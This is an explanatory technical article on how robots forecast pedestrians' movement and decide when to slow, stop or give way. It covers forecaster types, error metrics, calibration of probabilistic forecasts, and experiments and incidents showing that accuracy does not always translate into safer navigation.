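# When a robot should give way to people despite a confident forecast of their movement

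## Forecasting a person's movement and giving way

Delivery robots, robot arms and driverless cars have to move where people are moving too. A person may be somewhere else by the time the machine arrives, so many of these machines forecast where each nearby person will be over the next few seconds and plan around that forecast rather than the person's current position. The forecaster is the model that produces the forecast. The planner is the part that chooses the robot's next movements, given its goal and the forecast.

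Even a forecast that gives a very high probability of no conflict is sometimes wrong, so a robot that acts on every such forecast will occasionally drive at a person. If it stopped for everybody instead, it would hardly move. Its designers therefore need a rule for when it should slow, stop or let the person go first despite a forecast of no conflict.

### The loop

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, describe a complete system of this kind, which they ran in simulation and on a four-legged robot. One pass through it goes as follows:

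1. Cameras and laser sensors locate the people nearby, and tracking software joins each person's successive positions into a path.
2. The forecaster extends each path a fixed number of steps into the future.
3. The planner computes a movement for the robot over the same steps, weighing progress towards the goal against closeness to the forecast positions.
4. A separate check tests whether the whole movement keeps its distance from every forecast position, with a margin added for forecasting errors. If it fails, the software tries a short list of substitutes (holding, slowing, braking straight or in a turn). If none of those passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the software records that it had no movement it could certify.
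5. The robot carries out only the first step of the chosen movement. Then it senses again and starts over.

A robot can tolerate imperfect forecasts if it carries out only the first step of each plan, discards the rest, and plans again. A forecast that was wrong half a second ago has already been replaced, so most errors do no harm. The harmful errors come late, when the robot no longer has enough room to stop.

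### What a forecast contains

A forecaster's main input is the person's recent positions, sometimes with body pose, head direction or a map. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts forecasters by how they predict movement from these inputs. Some extend the person's current motion using equations from physics. Others learn typical patterns from recordings of people walking. A third group assumes that the person has a goal and computes how a sensible person would reach it.

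Most published comparisons of pedestrian forecasters use the same two sets of recordings, ETH and UCY, and the same timing. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (Liu and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) uses this setup, in which the recordings give a position every 0.4 seconds and the forecaster predicts the next twelve positions (4.8 seconds) from the previous eight (3.2 seconds). Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6.7 metres in those 4.8 seconds, enough to cross a room and leave it.

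The simplest forecast is a single path, which works poorly when a person has a real choice of where to go. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car in a lane whose arrows allow both going straight and turning left. Similarly, a person near a doorway may walk past or turn in, and the average of those two paths runs into the door frame.

Other forecasters therefore predict several paths and assign each a probability. The one in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) predicts six, each with its own spread, but the system gives the planner only the centre line of the most probable path. That path may have a probability of little more than one sixth, so the planner can be using a path that is probably wrong, with nothing in its input to indicate this.

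A forecast can also be a probability region. For each person at each future step, Liu and Olaverri-Monreal's model outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve spread over the floor), defined by a mean position, a standard deviation in each direction and the correlation between the two directions. If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres in both directions, the person has a 90% probability of being within 0.43 metres of the mean position. If it is 0.5 metres, that radius grows to 1.07 metres. The forecaster can also divide the floor into cells and give each a probability that someone will occupy it. Software can use either forecast to compute the probability that the person will enter the robot's path, which is the most important number for the robot.

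### Ways of giving way

A robot gives way when it slows, stops, waits or moves aside so that a person can move first or freely. This includes ordinary collision avoidance, such as braking because the forecast puts someone directly ahead, but it also includes cases where the forecast shows no conflict.

The mildest way to give way is to slow down slightly, which people may not even notice. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), a set of staged tests for mobile robots, requires more at a crossing, where the robot must approach slowly and then stop completely while the person keeps walking. In a corridor wide enough for only one, stopping does not help the person. The robot in *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021) instead backs up slowly, still facing the person, until it can turn off to one side, and waits there until they have passed.

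Backing away can be difficult for a robot. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) reports a test in the one-person corridor with a walker who never stopped. The robot slowed, tried to reverse, gave up and was hit. Stopping can also cause problems when there are several robots. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), on evacuating buildings, describes stopping on detecting a crowd as the industry default, and points out that a group of robots doing this in a narrow corridor blocks people trying to get out. Which of these actions is cautious depends on the space as much as on the speed.

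Giving way differs from obeying a spoken order. When somebody shouts "stop", the robot has to recognise the instruction and carry it out. In a similar case from the protocol's tests, the robot and a person both halt at a crossing, the person waves the robot on, and the robot has to interpret the gesture and continue. But someone walking while looking at a phone has given no instruction and may not know the robot is there, so the robot has to use its own estimate of the situation to decide whether to give way.

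### Three meanings of "confident"

Engineers call a forecast confident for three different reasons, and a forecast can have any one of these properties without the others.

A forecast of a person's movement may be narrow, meaning that it places the person within a small area. The less randomness the forecaster attributes to the person's behaviour, the narrower the forecast. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, which *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defines as the unpredictability inherent in vehicles' future movement.

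A forecast may give a high probability to some event, such as "this person will not enter the robot's path", without being narrow. If someone is wandering about at the far end of a hall, the forecast of their position may be metres wide while the probability that they stay out of the robot's way is still close to 100%. Conversely, a forecast of six very narrow paths with equal weights gives each path a probability of about 17%.

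Or there may be good grounds for trusting the forecaster in this situation. That is a fact about the model and its history, and no property of the forecast itself can establish it. The corresponding doubt is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In the standard decomposition the total spread of a forecast is the sum of the two:

Σ_total = Σ_aleatoric + Σ_epistemic

According to *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026), a large epistemic term can indicate thin data, a wrong model, or inputs unlike those in training. The paper also notes that a planner's immediate need is often only the aleatoric term. Giving the planner only that term is reasonable engineering, but the uncertainty estimate it receives can then leave out doubt about the forecaster.

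Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use "model confidence" in this last sense. They estimate it by comparing the person's actual steps with the steps that are likely under the model. A forecast is dangerous when it states a high probability on poor grounds. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, calls such forecasts "confidently inaccurate" and shows one leading to a collision between a small drone and a pedestrian.

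Forecasts have to be tested against what people do to find out whether events given a 99.9% probability happen 99.9% of the time. A forecaster can also be underconfident. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) shows one whose predicted regions were larger than they should have been.

### A robot in a corridor

Take a delivery robot moving along a corridor at 1 m/s. It needs 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

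d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 1 × 0.1 + 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres

A person approaches a side doorway at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking speed. *GDPR-Aware Trajectory Sharing for ISAC-Assisted Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the same speed for its simulated robot to match human pace. The forecaster gives a 99.9% probability that the person will not step into the robot's path.

The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake, covering 35 centimetres before it stops. In those 0.6 seconds the person walks 0.84 metres. Someone who turns towards the robot's path from closer than that can be in it before the robot has stopped. The forecast may also be out of date. At about three updates a second, the rate in the texting-pedestrian system, the robot travels 0.33 metres between forecasts, nearly its whole stopping distance. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance more than proportionally,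 because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 0.7 m/s the robot stops in 0.19 metres.

Small, slow robots can still injure people. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a lawsuit over a 2023 incident in a university parking garage. The plaintiff, a parking attendant then 73, alleges that a Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her, then reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down, fracturing her spine. The report does not indicate what the robot's software had forecast, if anything.

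Many planners would let the corridor robot drive on. Fisac and colleagues allowed their drone to follow any plan whose predicted probability of collision was 1% or less, and the forecast gives the person in the corridor only a 0.1% chance of entering the path at all. At that rate, a robot that met a hundred such people a day would have somebody step into its path about once every ten days. Whether that justifies slowing for all thousand people it meets in that time depends on how much harm a collision or a delay would do, and on whether the 0.1% is right.

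### Why a confident forecast can fail

Rudenko and colleagues state the assumption behind most forecasting, that people move non-erratically and towards goals. They reasonably add that without it the problem would be much harder or even ill-posed. But the assumption excludes some of the moments when a robot most needs to stop. A person who trips is not heading for a goal, and can fall sideways to where no sensible walking route would go.

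A forecaster that lacks a relevant fact can mispredict even purposeful movement. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a person walking towards a known destination swerves around a coffee spill that the robot has not detected. With model confidence fixed at a high setting, the robot keeps forecasting a path straight through the spill. Bajcsy gives the example of a pedestrian who visits two destinations in the model and then heads for a third that is not in it. In the corridor, the missing destination could be a second door on the robot's side.

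A robot cannot forecast the movement of a person its sensors have not yet detected. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US road-safety regulator's notice opening an investigation, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and sustained minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, as reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The regulator is therefore examining whether, before the child appeared, the car was driving carefully enough for a school street at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles nearby.

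Forecasts can also become less reliable in an unfamiliar place. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations used to train or calibrate a model and those it encounters in use. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) created such shifts by withholding certain kinds of road layout from the training data. For five vehicle forecasters, the average error at the end of the forecast rose by about 13% on the withheld layouts, compared with under 1% when they split the same data at random. The withheld roads were mostly simpler than the training roads, long and straight with few crossings. A forecaster trained in busy plazas may therefore be unreliable even in a quiet corridor.

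The robot itself can cause the last kind of failure. Some people step aside for it, some stop to look, and some don't react at all. A forecaster trained on people walking with no robot nearby has no examples of these reactions. When people change their movement in response to the robot's behaviour, the resulting distribution shift is called an interaction-driven shift. Giving way can also cause one. If the robot slows and the person takes that as an invitation to cross, a forecast that was sound for a robot at steady speed no longer holds. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When to Adapt* that not every such error is dangerous. A pedestrian who makes room for the robot also departs from the forecast, but leaves the robot more free space than the planner had counted on. However, a robot that relies on people making room may collide with those who do not.

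## How accurate forecasts are, and whether accuracy helps the robot

Forecasters range from a single subtraction to neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. Researchers usually rank them by the average distance between the forecast positions and where people actually went. Most experiments that have put forecasters into working robots or simulated cars have not found that more accurate forecasters help them do better among people, although one large driving study did.

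### From past positions to future ones

The simplest forecaster that allows for any movement assumes constant velocity. It takes the person's last step and repeats it:

p̂(t+k) = p(t) + k × [p(t) − p(t−1)]

Here p(t) is the current position, p(t−1) the one before it, and k the number of steps ahead. If someone moved 0.56 metres in the most recent step of 0.4 seconds, the forecast puts them 6.72 metres further along the same line after twelve steps. The method needs no training data, but it is sensitive to noise. A 5-centimetre error in measuring the most recent step grows to 60 centimetres by the twelfth predicted step.

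Goal-seeking forecasters start from the places a person might be heading for. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, cite a 2009 method by Ziebart and colleagues that uses inverse reinforcement learning. The software infers what people prefer and avoid from recordings of them walking, and turns this into a penalty for crossing each part of the floor. It can then compute low-penalty routes to each candidate destination, giving more weight to destinations that would explain the person's steps so far. Unlike a constant-velocity forecast, this forecast can bend around a table the person has not reached yet. It fails when the real destination is missing from the list, as with Bajcsy's pedestrian, who headed for a third destination.

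Learned sequence models don't need a list of destinations. Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, built a small one, with 262,000 parameters, which runs on a mobile robot's own computer. The software first converts past positions into velocities. An encoder processes these both forwards and backwards in time and condenses them into a list of numbers, which a decoder turns into future velocities. Adding those to the last known position gives the path. Training adjusts the parameters until the forecast velocities resemble the recorded ones. The model forecasts only one path, so it tends to round off turns. When a person turned sharply, it got the initial direction right but then forecast a gentler curve than the person took.

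Generative models avoid that commitment by taking random numbers as an extra input. Running such a model twenty times on the same past positions can produce twenty different paths. The Human Scene Transformer, a network published in 2023, instead outputs a fixed number of possible futures, each with a probability and a path for everyone in the scene.

Joint human-robot models compute the person's path together with the robot's. CoHAN, a planner from the Toulouse robotics laboratory LAAS-CNRS, searches for the pair of paths that best meets a set of criteria, including closeness, speed and whether the person can see the robot. It then uses the person's path from that pair as its forecast. Unlike a constant-velocity forecast, this accounts for the fact that people adjust to robots. But it also assumes who will adjust. If the person steps aside in the best pair of paths, the planner forecasts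 that they will do so and finds no conflict.

### Measuring the error

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and actual positions over the forecast period. For a forecast of T steps:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂(t) − p(t)‖

Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

FDE = ‖p̂(T) − p(T)‖

Both formulas need a single forecast path. For a forecaster that outputs N paths, researchers usually compare each one with what the person did and keep the smallest error:

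minADE = min over n of (1/T) × Σ ‖p̂ₙ(t) − p(t)‖

This is best-of-N error. For pedestrians N is typically 20, according to the survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

A robot cannot pick the best path this way, because it would need to know where the person went. Suppose a person is equally likely to walk straight on or to turn in at a doorway, and the two paths are 2 metres apart on average. A forecaster that outputs these two paths has a best-of-two error of zero. A planner that uses one of them is wrong half the time, and its average error is 1 metre. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a report by a team at the driverless-car company Waymo, also uses a measure that weights each path's error by the probability the forecaster gave it. In the doorway example that comes to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 metre, which better describes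 how accurate the forecast is for the planner.

Best-of-N error is relevant to a planner that guards against all N forecast paths at once, since it may be enough for one of them to be right. But the measure doesn't penalize errors in the other paths. A forecaster can therefore improve its score by spreading its guesses, and a planner that has to avoid all of them may find no way through.

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) compared a constant velocity model with generative networks in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*. To make the comparison fair, they added random angles to the model's direction (with a standard deviation of 25 degrees), drew twenty paths and kept the best. Although the random angles contained no information about the person, the average error fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres and the final error from 0.83 to 0.56. Both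 errors were then lower than those of the two generative networks in the comparison, Social GAN (0.32 and 0.60) and SoPhie (0.54 and 1.15).

### The 2019 result and the current leaders

Schöller and colleagues mainly found that, among forecasters that predict a single path, constant velocity had a lower average error on the ETH and UCY recordings than every network they tested, including two leading ones with errors of 0.44 and 0.45 metres. They trained the networks on four of the five scenes and tested them on the fifth. Most people in the Hotel scene walk along a different axis of the recording from most people in the other scenes. A standard recurrent network had an average error of 2.91 metres there, against 0.27 for constant velocity, apparently because the network had learned the layout of the training scenes. They also found that removing the older part of a person's track did not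 make a network's forecasts worse, so the networks were getting little from it.

That result no longer holds as a ranking on those recordings. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists MoFlow, a generative network from 2025, with an average error of 0.20 metres and a final error of 0.32, compared with 0.52 and 1.15 for constant velocity. Part of that gap arises because MoFlow is scored on the best of 20 predicted paths, while constant velocity predicts only one. When constant velocity is given random angles and twenty draws, its errors fall to 0.47 and 1.02, still more than double MoFlow's. LMTraj-SUP, a forecaster built on a language model, reaches 0.22 and 0.32 in the 2025 survey.

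Error figures from different papers are hard to compare, even when the papers use the same recordings. The constant-velocity method has no parameters to tune, yet its average error is 0.39 metres in one paper and 0.52 in the other. Schöller and colleagues kept tracks with as few as two future steps, which are easier to forecast, and this probably explains some of the difference. Al-Tawil and colleagues report 0.29 and 0.51 metres for a single path, which would be a large improvement on the 2019 results. However, their table also lists every competing method as single-path, and its figure for one of them, Social-STGCNN, is identical to the best-of-20 figure in Zhao and colleagues' table. The pictures of results in Al-Tawil and colleagues' paper also mark a "best prediction" among several samples, so I would not rely on the 0.29.

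The learned models' lead also shrinks in unfamiliar places. Zhao and colleagues took forecasters developed on ETH and UCY and tested them on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which gives positions in pixels. On ETH and UCY, the average error of EigenTrajectory, a neural network, was less than half that of constant velocity with random angles. On the Stanford data, it was only about 11% lower (14.6 pixels against 16.3). The most accurate forecaster on the Stanford data, with an error of 12.6 pixels, was a short Python program that a language model had written. Most of the program's twenty predicted paths are variations on walking straight ahead.

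Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, ran a similar test with 43.5 hours of overhead recordings from five countries. MoFlow's best-of-20 error rose from 0.21 metres on ETH and UCY to 0.31 on the new recordings, even though many of the people recorded were standing still and so were easy to forecast. For people moving faster than 0.5 m/s, its average error was 0.54 metres and its final error 1.06. The 2021 network AgentFormer did equally well on them (0.54 and 1.05). Even the best of 20 forecasts from MoFlow, a current leader, therefore ends about a metre from a walking person's actual position after 4.8 seconds, and a planner that uses only one forecast will usually have a less accurate one.

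### One planner with five forecasters

Stratton and colleagues tested whether lower forecast error helps a real robot. They ran the same experiment at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse. Two participants at a time built towers from coloured blocks at six small tables around a 3.5-metre square. They had to carry blocks across the middle while a robot drove between the tables, supposedly to monitor their progress. The robot in Ann Arbor was a Stretch, which is slim and weighs 24.5 kg. The one in Toulouse was a PR2, which weighs 227 kg. The analysis covers 80 participants, 40 at each site.

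Each pair did the task five times, in varying order, with a different forecast in the robot's planner each time:

- **No prediction:** the planner had no information about people at all.
- **Static:** people stay where they are.
- **Constant velocity:** people continue at their current speed and direction.
- **Human Scene Transformer:** the planner received one path per person, drawn from the most likely of the network's twenty futures.
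- **CoHAN:** the joint model, which assumes that people and robot share the work of avoiding each other.

The planner itself stayed the same. At each update it sampled 2,000 possible movements and scored them for progress towards the next table, intrusion on people's personal space and staying inside the square. The forecasts covered the usual 4.8 seconds, and their average displacement errors, in metres, were as follows:

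| Forecaster | Ann Arbor | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| CoHAN | 1.51 | 0.95 |

The constant-velocity method was the most accurate at both sites, but its error was roughly two to three times as large as on the ETH and UCY datasets. People fetching blocks in a small room keep stopping and turning, and few walk in a straight line for 4.8 seconds.

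At both sites, lower forecast error was associated with lower team productivity, which the researchers defined as the average of the person's and the robot's rates of reaching goals. They had expected the opposite. Lower error had no significant relationship with how much discomfort or workload people reported, though it was associated with smoother human movement. Walking speed may explain part of the productivity result, since faster walkers reach their goals sooner but are harder to forecast because they cover more ground. The statistical model accounts for differences between participants, but not for changes in one person's speed between trials.

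The robot with no prediction scored higher on team productivity than the robot using either cooperative model, the Human Scene Transformer or CoHAN. The scoring and the robot's low speed both weaken this as evidence for ignoring people. The robot's own goals count for half of the score, so a robot that never gives way gains directly. The researchers also capped its speed at 0.3 m/s. At that speed, it could stop in about 5 centimetres if it had the corridor robot's reaction time and braking, and anybody could walk around it. Participants reported more discomfort with the robot with no prediction than with the one using the Human Scene Transformer, but they moved most smoothly around the robot with no prediction, and some said it seemed more predictable.

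At the opposite extreme, the static forecast made the robot slow. *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), which describes the recordings from the experiment, calls this forecast highly conservative in close quarters, where people get through by relying on one another to move aside.

The researchers also tested the assumption behind the cooperative models. They calculated each party's "responsibility", a measure of how much its movements help to avoid a coming collision. The value is negative when the movements make the collision more direct. In Ann Arbor the robot averaged 0.032 and people averaged −0.041. In Toulouse the robot averaged 0.183 and people 0.024. People did less to avoid collisions than the robot at both sites, and in Ann Arbor they made conflicts slightly worse on average.

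This probably hurt CoHAN most, because it assumes that the person and the robot give way equally. Its error was 0.56 metres higher in Ann Arbor than in Toulouse, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 metres for the other three forecasters. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the robot's size mattered. People in Ann Arbor often ignored the small Stretch and reached around it to place their blocks, whereas the PR2 used in Toulouse is hard to ignore. They cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the sites, such as culture and age. The result suggests that a rule about giving way should not count on the person to move.

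It is uncertain how far the findings apply to other robots and other groups of people. Half the participants in Ann Arbor were 18 to 22 and the rest under 30, and nobody in Toulouse was over 39, so the study provides no evidence about children or older people. A motion-capture system supplied everyone's exact position, which a robot in a hospital would not have. The forecasters also ran at different rates, from 50 updates a second for constant velocity to 8 for CoHAN, although pilot tests suggested that 8 was enough. The study's measures do not include collisions or near misses. The study is good evidence that displacement error is a poor guide to productivity and comfort in a crowded room with a slow robot, but it does not show whether a better forecaster would prevent rare collisions at higher speed.

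### Evidence from driving

Driving researchers have asked the same question in simulation, where they can test more forecasters at higher speeds. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, ran eight forecasters with two planners in a simulator whose road users react to the car. Average displacement error on a fixed set of recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance, a combined score for safety, comfort and efficiency. Error measured during the simulated drives correlated strongly with performance for both planners.

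The difference comes largely from interaction-driven shift, which fixed recordings cannot show because the road users in them respond only to what the original car did. Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch between forecast error on recordings and driving performance to this effect with the simpler planner, and 70% with the more advanced one.

An accurate forecast can also help less than a rough one if computing it uses up time the planner needs. With the simulator running in real time, constant velocity, which takes about a millisecond, scored 0.753 with the sophisticated planner. LaneGCN, a network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. When the simulation ran thirty times slower, so that the planner had time to spare, the scores were almost level at 0.761 and 0.742.

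*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined three leading forecasters, and cut-down versions of each, with two other planners. Greater accuracy on recordings did not always produce better driving. In some cases, the car drove as well or better with a forecaster that had up to 86% fewer parameters than the full version. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that consistency between successive forecasts matters. This is plausible because a car will brake and release repeatedly if its forecast for a pedestrian flips between crossing and waiting. Tran and colleagues, however, found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the road users in Bouzidi and colleagues' simulations replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car.

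The best evidence that more accurate forecasts improve driving comes from the Waymo report. Its researchers trained models of the same design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, and then adapted them to drive a simulated car. Forecast error and the number of failed drives both fell as the researchers used more computing power for training. They argue that earlier studies missed this because they compared models that differed in many ways at once. That criticism is fair, and the result is somewhat encouraging for a developer enlarging a single model. But a drive also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The test therefore partly measured how well the model imitated a person, which is close to what forecast error measures.

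Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for complete driving systems. Displacement error in this study is the distance between the path a system planned for its own car and the path a human driver took, so the results bear only indirectly on forecasts of other people. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between displacement error and driving score in simulation was −0.36 (p = 0.43). A negative correlation would be expected if accuracy helped, but with only seven systems it could easily be chance. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score. According to *LaWanle* (2026), it also collided in 89% of runs in a separate test with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles.

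A score based on checking the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems (p = 0.002). Eight systems is still a small sample, and the driving score is itself biased. Under the rules for the seven-system comparison, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, while each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian. A car that often gives way could do badly on such a benchmark for reasons unrelated to its forecasts.

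### Equal errors, unequal danger

Displacement error also does not measure the direction of a mistake. Stratton and colleagues give the example of a forecast that underestimates a person's speed. The planner then wrongly calculates that the robot has time to pass in front of the person, and the robot blocks their path.

Suppose the corridor robot is 2.5 metres from a point where its path crosses a person's. At 1 m/s, it reaches the point after 2.5 seconds and clears it after 3.5 seconds. The person is 4.2 metres from the point, walking at 1.4 m/s, and reaches it after 3 seconds. One forecaster predicts that the person will walk at 1.0 m/s, and another predicts 1.8 m/s. Both are wrong by 0.4 m/s, so over 4.8 seconds each has an average displacement error of 1.04 metres and a final displacement error of 1.92 metres.

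The slower forecast has the person arriving after 4.2 seconds. The robot would be clear by then, so the planner keeps it moving, but the person arrives sooner than forecast and the two reach the crossing together. A corrected forecast could still prevent this, but only if it arrived within about 2.1 seconds, while the robot still had the 35 centimetres it needs to stop. The faster forecast has the person arriving after 2.3 seconds, so the planner slows the robot to let them pass, which delays it briefly.

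In Stratton and colleagues' experiment, an average error of a metre was typical. They grouped forecasts by displacement error in steps of 5 centimetres and found that errors in speed and directness of path varied widely within each group, even where displacement error was low. Someone choosing a forecaster for a robot that has to give way would learn more from a separate count of how often people reached the crossing point earlier than forecast.

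## Whether a forecaster's stated confidence is reliable

A robot can cope with an inaccurate forecast if the forecast includes a realistic estimate of its own error. When the region where the person may be is large, the planner can slow the robot down or leave more room. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a person should be inside its 90% regions 90% of the time. Better training brings some forecasters close to this on familiar scenes, but much of the improvement disappears on unfamiliar ones.

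### Testing calibration

For a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast, the test uses the squared Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far the person ended up from the forecast position, relative to the forecast's own spread:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the person's actual position, μ is the forecast mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread in each direction and the correlation between directions. If the standard deviation σ is the same in every direction, d is the distance from the mean divided by σ. Someone half a metre from the mean is at d = 1 if σ is 0.5 metres, and at d = 2.5 if σ is 0.2 metres.

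If the forecast distribution is correct, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that the person is within k standard deviations is then:

P(d ≤ k) = 1 − e^(−k²/2)

This gives 39% for the one-sigma region, 86% for two sigma and 99% for three. The first two are well below the 68% and 95% that apply in one dimension, because the person has to be close to the mean in both directions.

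To run the test, researchers take recordings that the forecaster has not trained on, compute d² for each person at each future step, and count how many fall inside each region. If too few do, the forecaster is overconfident. If too many do, it is underconfident. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell did this for several pedestrian forecasters in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*. Three of their results show how differently a forecaster can fail:

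| Region | Should hold | DSTIGCN, ETH scene | Social-LSTM, Hotel scene | Social-LSTM with an added penalty, University scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sigma | 39% | 32% | 50% | 89% |
| Two sigma | 86% | 50% | 72% | 99% |
| Three sigma | 99% | 62% | 84% | over 99% |

DSTIGCN, a graph network from 2025, was overconfident at every level. Its three-sigma regions missed 38% of positions, when they should have missed 1%. Social-LSTM, an older recurrent network, was underconfident in its inner region, which was too large, and overconfident in its outer region, which was too small. The outer region matters more for deciding when to give way, because that decision depends on the probability of unlikely movements.

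Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also compute the mean calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated and actual shares over 100 confidence levels. An error of 0.1 means that the two differ by ten percentage points on average.

### Why training gets the regions wrong

Researchers usually train Gaussian forecasters by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the forecast gave a high probability to the place where the person went. For a circular region with standard deviation σ, and a distance r between the forecast mean and the person, it is:

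NLL = 2 ln σ + r²/(2σ²) + constant

The first term penalizes large regions, and the second penalizes misses, more heavily when the region is small. Over many forecasts that share one σ, the total is lowest when σ² is half the mean squared error, which is the correct value if the errors are Gaussian. Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues (2026) defend this kind of training in *DD-MDN* because negative log-likelihood is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can get the best expected score only by stating the true distribution.

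That argument is correct, but it only helps if errors in training resemble errors in use. A network trained on few recordings can fit them much more closely than it will predict the movement of new people, and it learns σ from the smaller training errors. If its errors on new people are twice as large as in training, its 86% region will contain only 39% of their actual positions.

The bell curve can also be the wrong shape. If most people walk straight on and a few turn off, the few large errors raise σ. The one-sigma region is then too large for most people, while the three-sigma region can still be too small for those who turn. This would produce the pattern that Social-LSTM showed on the Hotel scene.

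Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues give two other reasons. A network can often reduce the loss more easily by improving the mean than by learning a good σ. The loss is also lower when d² is small, although d² should vary widely if the forecast is right. The second reason is less convincing, because enlarging the region to reduce d² also increases the first term of the formula. It does explain the last column of the table, where training added a penalty on Mahalanobis distance. The network could reduce that penalty by enlarging its regions, and the one-sigma region held 89% of positions.

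### A loss that targets calibration

The new loss in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* builds the calibration test into training. At each time step, the software collects d² for all the pedestrians, smooths the values into a distribution, and measures the average gap between this distribution and the chi-squared one. A second term penalizes the distance between the forecast mean and the person's actual position. The loss doesn't change the network's design, so developers can retrain existing forecasters with it.

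The researchers retrained four forecasters on each of four datasets (ETH, Hotel, Zara and University), using 70% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. Calibration error fell in 15 of the 16 cases. For DSTIGCN, the mean calibration error over the four datasets fell from 0.109 to 0.056.

The best single result was 0.026, for DSTIGCN on the University data. Even there, the three-sigma region held about 97% of positions instead of 99%, so people left it nearly three times as often as forecast. The corridor robot's decision depended on a stated probability of 99.9%, which is even further into the tail, and an average over 100 levels is a poor guide to reliability at that level.

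### Whether better calibration helps the planner

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues then placed a simulated robot in the test recordings and had it cross each scene. Its planner limited the estimated probability of collision and kept the robot a minimum distance from each forecast mean. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone or freezing.

With the new loss, DSTIGCN's average displacement error on the ETH data rose from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Yet its calibration error fell from 0.157 to 0.060, and the planner's success rate rose from 80% to 91%. The forecasts were less useful for locating people, but their regions were now large enough to keep the robot away from them. The robot's average path grew from 15.8 to 20.6 metres, and its travel time roughly doubled. There were only 44 ETH scenarios, so the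 higher success rate amounts to about five more successful runs.

Across the 16 pairings of forecaster and dataset, the success rate rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one. Three of the falls were on the Hotel data, where the new loss had improved those forecasters' calibration only modestly. In those three, it fell by two to four percentage points, or one to three runs out of 64. The other two falls were on ETH, for Social-LSTM, whose calibration had hardly changed, and Social-STGCNN, whose calibration had become worse. Paths became longer in 15 of the 16 pairings.

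These results suggest that a large improvement in calibration helps, but they don't show whether the benefit came from better calibration or from added caution. A planner that simply enlarged the old forecaster's regions might have avoided as many collisions, but the researchers did not test this.

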